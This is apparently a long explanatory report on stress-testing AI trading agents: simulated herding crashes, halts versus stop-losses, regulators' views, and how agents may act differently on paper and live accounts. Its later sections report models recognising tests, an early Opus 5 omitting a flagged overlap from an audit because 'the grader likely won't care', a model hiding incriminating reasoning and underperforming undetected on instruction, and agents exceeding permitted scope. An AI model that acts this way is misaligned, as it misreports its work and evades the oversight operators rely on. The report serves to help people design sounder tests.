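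With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell 17.3% instead of 9.2%. The first fall put the agents' positions at a loss, which is when DeepSeek tends to sell, and their orders arrived while the large program was still selling or had only just finished. If all 400 sold within one 240-second cycle, they would add 500 shares a second, enough to lower the price by another $6.25 and bring the fall to about 15%. The rest probably comes from several agents sometimes selling in the same few seconds, when liquidity is already thin. Luna's agents added nothing to this crash because they ignore price changes.

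On its own, the false report lowered the price by only 0.1% in a market without agents. With 400 agents of any of the three models, the price fell by about 9.6%, and it crashed (fell at least 5%) in all of those runs. Together, the agents held no more shares than the smaller program sold, but they sold them in four minutes, while the program took ten.

### Halting and selling

Wang and Saxena tested two controls outside the model. An automatic halt freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes if the price drops unusually fast within a minute. A set of hard limits caps each position at 300 shares and stops an agent from trading once it has lost more than 3% of a full position. The table gives the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents.

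| Setting | False report | Smaller sell program | Larger sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The automatic halt works because it reacts within seconds, while the agents' sales would have been spread over four minutes. The first few sales trigger it, so the remaining agents cannot sell. The hard limits remove the added fall in the larger crash because they revoke DeepSeek's permission to trade when its position is about 3% down, which is when it sells most readily. The hard limits are less effective against the false report because the agents sell before they have lost anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed.

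When a stop-loss at the same 3% level replaced the halt, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs (three shocks, three models, 50 runs each). If the agents all start with shares worth about $100, their stops all sit near $97. Unlike the models' own decisions, the stops don't wait for a 240-second cycle, so 120,000 shares can reach the market almost at once. At the lowest price impact, $0.0004 per share, those sales would lower the price by $48 before the value traders can respond, and the fall itself increases the impact. The 50 exceptions were probably the runs with Luna and the smaller program, where the price fell only 2.6% and never reached the stops.

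The stops in these runs bypassed the automatic halt, and all 150 runs of the larger crash collapsed even with the halt switched on. An operator could easily make the same mistake, because exempting protective sales from a halt seems sensible and would appear to work in a drill on one paper account.

Wang and Saxena conclude that when many agents trade the same stock, an agent that breaches a limit should stop trading but keep its position. This conflicts with the interest of a single operator, who may be better off selling before everyone else. The advice is also hard to follow with borrowed money, which the simulated agents don't use, because the broker or exchange will sell if the operator doesn't. For a real operator, halting is a safe default only if the position is small enough to survive the fall in price without a forced sale.

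### Why the exchange pause missed the false report

Within weeks of the 2010 crash, the SEC worked with FINRA on trial circuit breakers for individual stocks. American exchanges now use a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's version for large stocks, the price can't move more than 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

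The pause did not start in any of 300 false-report runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrive over four minutes, so the five-minute average falls along with the price. If a price is steady at $100 for one minute and then falls evenly to $92 over the next four, the average is (1 × 100 + 4 × 96) ÷ 5 = $96.80. The lower boundary is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price has fallen 8% without reaching it.

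In the larger crash, trading paused about twice per run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. Their orders waited during each pause and went ahead afterwards. A system that restarts by sending its old orders would do the same in a real market, so an operator should test how it handles waiting orders when a trading pause ends.

### How much depends on the assumptions

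In a market where the asset is always worth $100, the price must recover, so holding beats selling low. Wang and Saxena therefore tested a permanent 8% drop in the true value. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind people who held. With both controls, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. This addresses the concern that a fixed value favors holding, but only for a single piece of bad news. The test doesn't cover a value that keeps falling for days, where selling early would have been better.

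A less obvious assumption is that value traders never leave the market. They have no limits of their own and buy 80 shares a second per dollar however far the price has dropped. In 2010, buyers were the first to leave. Halving the number of value traders deepened the larger crash to 18.4% without agents and 31.6% with 400, and the two controls still removed almost all of the difference. But that test kept the reduced number fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when buyers leave as the price falls. If the value traders also had automatic halts, the finding that halts do no harm might no longer hold.

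Real agents are more varied than 400 copies of one model on one schedule. The larger crash grew by at least 3.5 percentage points in each of the 15 market settings, including one that mixed the three models and one that gave agents five different investor personalities. The effect of the false report was more sensitive to variation among agents. When agents decided at their own intervals of between one and ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in only 13% of runs, while 600 did so in 97%. Varied schedules therefore raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash. Faster agents deepened the larger crash because they sold into the fall sooner, and it reached 35.9% when they decided every 60 seconds.

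The market is also thin. Selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which would be unusual for a large company's stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run with the false report. That is about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood had in September 2026, but those customers would all have to use the same model and each hold $30,000 of the same stock. If they held $3,000 each, a crash would take at least ten times as many customers.

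The agents' habits come from nine answers per market situation, given by three inexpensive models. Resampling those answers usually put the 17.3% figure between 15.8% and 18.1%. Results for the smaller program varied far more, with 300 DeepSeek agents crashing the market in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs. Wang and Saxena also let Luna make live decisions on the false report, using prices that its own agents had moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the recorded answers.

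Using 17.3% as a forecast for any real stock would be a mistake. The comparison between halting and selling is more believable, because simultaneous sales overwhelm buyers in almost any market model. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in August 2015, when stop orders filled far below their trigger prices.

### The cost of false halts

An automatic halt that triggers too easily also costs money, and the simulated one is very sensitive. It triggers when the price falls by three times its normal one-minute variation. With random noise of one cent a second, that variation is at most about 8 cents (0.01 × √60), so a fall of 23 cents or less can trigger the halt. One agent selling 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents, so two agents who each sell that many in the same minute could halt trading for everyone.

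In an hour with no shock, the halt fired an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, which trade more. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so Gemini's agents were unable to trade for up to 24 minutes of the hour on average. Raising the threshold to five times the normal variation cut the average number of halts to 0.2 and 1.5. With both controls on, the falls stayed within 1.5 percentage points of what they would have been without agents.

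The position cap also had the drawback of reducing trading. Gemini's agents traded 9.8% of their holdings per hour without controls and 4.1% with both. The cap of 300 shares equalled their starting position, so they couldn't buy anything until they had sold. When Wang and Saxena raised it to 600, trading returned to 9.8%, and the falls under the hard limits changed by no more than 0.1 points.

For a real stock, an operator can estimate the number of false halts before choosing a threshold. If one-minute price changes followed a normal distribution, a fall of three standard deviations or more would occur in 0.135% of minutes. An American trading day has 390 minutes, so a halt set at that threshold would fire falsely about every other day. Real prices have more extreme moves than a normal distribution, so the true rate is probably higher. A paper account works well for counting false halts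 because the count depends on live prices, not on fills.

An unnecessary ten-minute halt hardly matters for a system that buys shares once a day, but a market maker can't adjust its positions during the halt, and the price may move against them. If many market makers use the same threshold, their false halts could remove buyers from a market under only mild stress.

### The Bank of England's position

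Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened with AI, and wanted stress tests specific to it. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter to the committee dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The letter says that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risks could increase rapidly. It says the Bank will include AI scenarios in its broader stress tests, but does not promise a separate AI test.

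In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could make a stressed market more volatile. Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, though as a question for further work rather than a proposal.

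In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also warned that trading agents might collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month the committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

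These are warnings about what may happen, not findings. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The survey covers financial firms, so it provides little evidence about retail customers who connect their own agents to a broker.

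### Tests that include other traders

Replaying market data from the flash crash of 6 May 2010 can show whether a system halts in time and whether it tries to sell into a market with almost no bids, but not what would have happened if 1,000 similar systems had been selling too.

Replays are also less reliable for testing language models, which may remember the event. Wang and Saxena gave Gemini a false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, saying that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in 28% of its decisions, and most of its other answers named the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. An operator who replays a famous crash should therefore also run it with the names and dates changed, and compare the two results.

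A simulation in which orders move the price can show feedback, even without a realistic model of the whole market. The operator can code the price formula above in a few lines and run 1, 10 and 100 copies of the trading system in it, first with limits that halt trading and then with limits that trigger selling. If 100 copies do far worse than one, the system depends on other traders behaving differently from it.

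*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) presents an open-source simulated stock market in which language models with different strategies compete. The simulation includes an order book and partial fills, which Wang and Saxena's formula leaves out, so it is better suited to testing how a large exit order fills. However, the other traders are simulated, and the result depends largely on how many there are and how they trade.

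In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched its own market simulation project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes plans to have language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, compare them with simple rule-based agents, look for what makes them act alike, and try ways to change their behavior. The project, which is still under way, should help explain herding in general, but it won't test the limits on any particular customer's agent.

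The Bank of England has also run exercises in which real firms say how they would respond to a crisis, learn how the others responded, and respond again. These come closer to the conditions of a stressed market, because each firm's reaction changes the conditions for the next round. But they test what firms say they would do, and a firm may believe its systems would halt when they would actually sell.

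A test across a whole exchange could show how firms' limits affect one another in a crash. Firms would connect the software they use for live trading to a copy of the exchange, which would then simulate a crash that triggered their limits together. American exchanges and their members already hold joint tests every year, but mainly to check that they can trade from backup sites. No regulator appears to have run an exercise in which many firms' trading systems reach their loss limits together. Such a test would be expensive, and firms might not want to reveal where their limits are.

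Brokers could do a simpler version without any simulation. A broker can see all its own customers' stop orders, so it can add up how many shares they would sell at each price. If 2,000 agents each hold 300 shares of a company with a stop at $97, 600,000 shares will go on sale at that price. The broker can compare this with the number of shares that normally trade in a minute, and warn customers or ask them to move their stops before the price gets there.

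## Whether an AI trader behaves the same with real money

An order cap outside the model doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so an operator can test it in paper trading using only made-up orders. Those tests don't show whether the model will trade on a live account as it did on paper. A broken cap can go unnoticed for months if the agent behaves well, and even a working cap won't stop an agent from losing money all day in small orders. Some agents went beyond their permitted scope in 2026 tests, which supports using limits that don't depend on the agent. In one OpenAI test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

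An agent that behaves well in paper trading may behave differently in a live account. The model may recognize the paper account as a test, or it may already remember a crash that the test replays. Its choices also vary from run to run, and something may change after the test.

### Recognizing a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Each model's result (its AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models ranged from 76% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 89% (Claude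 Opus 4.6), and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

Li and colleagues also summarize a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which the best scores were 83% overall and 95% on tasks where the model acted as an agent. The 95% figure is probably more relevant to a trading agent. The two studies used different records, so they don't show a trend. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that the best model in the 2025 study still did worse than a simple human baseline.

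These scores measure what a model can do when somebody asks. They don't show whether it thinks about tests unprompted, or acts differently because of them. Developers partly cover the first point by counting how often a model mentions a possible test in its written reasoning:

- In 2025, Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, according to Li and colleagues. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.
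- In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".
- In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 included results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Opus 5 mentioned a possible test in only 9.8% of ordinary runs.

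The Institute attributes the low figure for Opus 5 mainly to its more realistic test scenarios. When given pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, Opus 5 identified the real one 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7.

A model that doesn't mention a test may still treat the task as one. Anthropic gave an early version of Opus 5 an expense audit that didn't mention grading, and used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. The model noticed that two rules covered the same receipt, and wrote that it would count both charges and point out the overlap. At that moment the tool's description was "the grader likely won't care". The final report counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap. The translation may be inaccurate, but an operator who read only the model's written reasoning would have had no reason to suspect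 that it was thinking about a grader.

Written reasoning may also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined had internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones. It also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model talked about tests so often that the results were unreliable. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason, saying "we do not trust it to be representative" of real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

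None of these measurements involved a trading account, so applying them to paper trading takes some guesswork. A paper account does contain clues that the money isn't real. Alpaca uses different web addresses for paper and live trading, its default paper balance is a round $100,000, and large paper orders fill at the best quoted price. Li and colleagues asked models, among other things, whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world, which it would not on a paper account.

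It's also unclear which way the behavior would change. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. An agent that is more cautious on paper is the dangerous case, because the operator would give it more authority than its live behavior would justify. An agent that is more reckless on paper might just fail tests that it would have passed with real money. An agent could also mistake a live account for a test, perhaps because the account holds only $1,000 and has a $100 order cap, and might then trade carelessly with real money.

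Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness, and the models' safety-related behavior changed too. It therefore seems unwise to assume that recognizing a test has no effect on a trading agent, although most agents may have little reason to behave differently in a test most of the time.

### The same situation, a different trade

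A model may act differently when given the same situation again, even if the possibility of a test plays no part in its decision. Barton and colleagues ran three models three times each on 280 situations that their trading agents had faced. They removed the option of staying out of the market, so the models had to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%.

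This variation had no measurable economic cost. Many of the strategies were worded loosely enough that more than one trade could satisfy them, and the changed choices performed about as well as the unchanged ones. However, the picks as a whole were no better than chance, so the similar performance offers limited reassurance.

For someone testing limits, the average result matters less than which trades the agent might attempt. An agent that buys shares in one run and opens a leveraged short position in the next will run into different limits. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each model has one most likely trade in every situation, chooses it with the same probability each time, and rarely repeats any other. If all three choices match in 65% of situations, as they did for Claude Fable 5, that probability is the cube root of 0.65, or about 87%. For the Qwen models, it is between 37%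 and 46%, so a single paper run would usually miss most of the trades they might attempt.

Repeating a test is much more useful for a model than for an order cap, which does the same thing every time. If a model does something dangerous in 2% of its answers to a situation, one test has a 98% chance of missing it. With 30 independent tests, the chance of seeing it at least once is 45%, and with 150 it is 95%.

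Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, should make its choices more repeatable. Barton and colleagues used 0.6. But testing at a lower temperature than the live system uses would make the agent look more consistent than it is.

### Remembering the crash

Replaying a famous crash may test what a model remembers instead of how it reacts. In Wang and Saxena's replay of the 2013 White House hoax, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions with the original wording and in 96% with one name changed. An operator who tested only the original wording would conclude that the agent resisted false news well.

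A model recognizes some past events more reliably than others. When Wang and Saxena also used the exact text of a fake Eli Lilly tweet from 2022, Gemini sold in 97% of decisions. So the operator can't assume that a model will or won't recognize an old hoax.

GPT-5.6 Luna responded more usefully to two of the false reports by asking for confirmation, which could also work against a hoax that nobody has seen before. It held its position in 318 of 324 decisions on the altered White House report and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and 307 of those replies said the news needed confirmation. However, Luna sold every time it saw a fake company press release from 2000 with the company's name changed, and 77% of the time it saw the invented report of an SEC investigation. Passing two of these tests and failing two is a good reason to use several kinds of false news.

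Replaying a recent crash doesn't solve the problem either, because the model may already know how it ended. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, so it covers the stock market falls of 2010 and 2015 and the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025. A later event may be safe to replay, but there are few to choose from, and an agent that can search the web may look up the outcome.

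### Changes after the test

An operator may not be using the same model it tested, even if the name hasn't changed. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Anthropic's safety filters can pass a request from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Ordinary trading requests probably don't trigger these filters often, but the operator should check which model answered.

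Published results go out of date in the same way. Twelve of the 15 trading designs that Wang and Saxena rated reportedly used GPT-4 family models. The code for TradingAgents, one of the 15, now uses GPT-6 Sol by default, so anyone who downloads it today can't rely on the behavior described in the original paper.

Small changes to the screen or data feed can affect an agent's trades as much as a new model. Agents in the DXAP fleet saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. Barton and colleagues found that agents chose the third-placed asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which just missed the list, although market conditions for the two were similar. If the live version of an app showed five assets instead of three, the agent would probably trade differently, even with the same model and prompt.

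Some agents also update themselves and keep those updates from one decision to the next, which Xia and colleagues call "self-evolution". Some of these agents rewrite their strategy code or reorganize the system. AllPath, whose nightly review revised its trading rules, is a mild example.

An agent's memory can change even when nobody intends it to. Of the 77,269 memory operations that Barton and colleagues recorded, about two-thirds were attempts to condense the memory file, and 40% of those made the file longer. After a month of such changes, the agent on the live account may be working from notes that didn't exist during the test.

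### Comparing paper and live accounts

The obvious test is to run the same agent on a paper account and a live one and compare its trades. None of the main studies of LLM traders described so far isolates the effect of real money. Barton and colleagues had both kinds of account but pooled them. Their earlier fleet traded only real money, but it also used a different model, different markets and higher fees, so comparing the two fleets wouldn't isolate the effect either. Wang and Saxena described positions to their models without opening any. Zhang's AllPath used a paper account and a ledger that never sent an order.

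Profits would again be a poor basis for the comparison, since groups of agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart in one of Barton and colleagues' trials. Running two paper accounts and two real-money accounts would help, because the gap between the two paper accounts shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

An operator can test whether a model trades differently with real money by saving the information the live agent received before each decision and giving it to the same model again, with only the account label changed from "live" to "paper". This is better than running live and paper accounts side by side, because different fills soon leave the two agents with different positions. The test puts no extra money at risk, and any consistent difference between the decisions must come from the label.

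The number of answers needed depends on how rare the behavior is. Suppose the model breaks a rule in 5% of answers labeled "paper", and the operator wants to notice if the rate is 10% with the label "live". The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, gives

answers per label ≈ 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

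In one of Barton and colleagues' trials, running 416 situations cost $8.25 with a Qwen model (about 2 cents each) and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 (about 49 cents each). At those prices, 860 answers would cost about $17 with the Qwen model or $420 with Claude Fable 5.

This test is unreliable if the model detects from other details that every answer is part of an experiment, regardless of the label. It may then give the same answers under both labels and still trade differently on the real account.

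### Closing the gap

An operator can make the paper test more like live trading in several ways, each with a cost.

| Precaution | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the account type from the agent | A separate program between the agent and the broker | Unrealistic fills, or files the agent can read, may give it away |
| Use altered or invented shocks | Time to write them, and false search results to match | The model may notice that the event is artificial |
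| Repeat each case | A few cents to half a dollar per answer | Situations that nobody thought to test |
| Fix the model version | Missing later improvements, until the provider withdraws the version | Memory, news and the data feed still change |
| Retest after any change | Money, and a delay before each update | Changes that the operator doesn't know about |

To hide the account type, the separate program should hold the login and give the agent the same tool names, account format and starting balance in paper and live trading. It can also make paper fills worse by adding the delays and slippage measured on small live orders. If the agent can run code or read files on the same computer, the operator has to keep the settings somewhere else.

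Once the system has a small live account, the operator can check whether the disguise works. In a separate session, to keep the question out of the agent's memory, the operator shows the model 50 pairs of trading records, each with one paper and one live record, and asks which is live. Guessing would get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high is unlikely to be luck. A lower score is weaker evidence, because the model may not answer honestly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption in their kind of study.

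The operator can change the names and dates in a historical crash and also multiply every price by the same number, such as 1.37, which keeps the percentage moves the same. The operator must then also adjust position sizes and any dollar limits.

But altering an event can make it look more like a test. An agent that reads about a fictional bank failure may search for it and find nothing. If it then refuses to trade, it could be showing good judgment about false news, or it could have recognized the test. Supplying false search results removes this clue, but it takes more work and gives the model more invented text that it might recognize as fake. No single test seems to rule out both that the model remembers the event and that it recognizes the test, so it's probably best to use some real events and some invented ones, and to trust the worse result.

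Keeping an older model so that its paper-trading results still apply can leave a trading system less secure. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra failed to resist hidden instructions in outside content 0.21% of the time. The older model failed 3.77% of the time, about 18 times as often. When a new version is this much safer, it makes more sense to switch and repeat the paper-trading tests.

Retesting is easier with a fixed set of situations. The operator might choose 20, including a frozen price, a false headline and a position close to its loss limit, and run each one 30 times. Each run should start from the same saved copy of the agent's memory, because the agent might otherwise remember earlier runs. Barton and colleagues suggest attaching to every order a record of what the agent saw and which versions of the prompt and settings were in force. The operator can also use these records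 to see when something has changed.

At the prices above, the 600 answers would cost about $12 with the Qwen model and $294 with Claude Fable 5. Either amount is affordable after an occasional update. If an agent revises its own rules every night, testing each revision would cost about $250 or $6,200 over a month of 21 trading days, and the second figure is more than many retail accounts hold. Applying the revisions once a month and testing them together would cost less, but the agent would then trade for weeks on rules it had already marked for correction.
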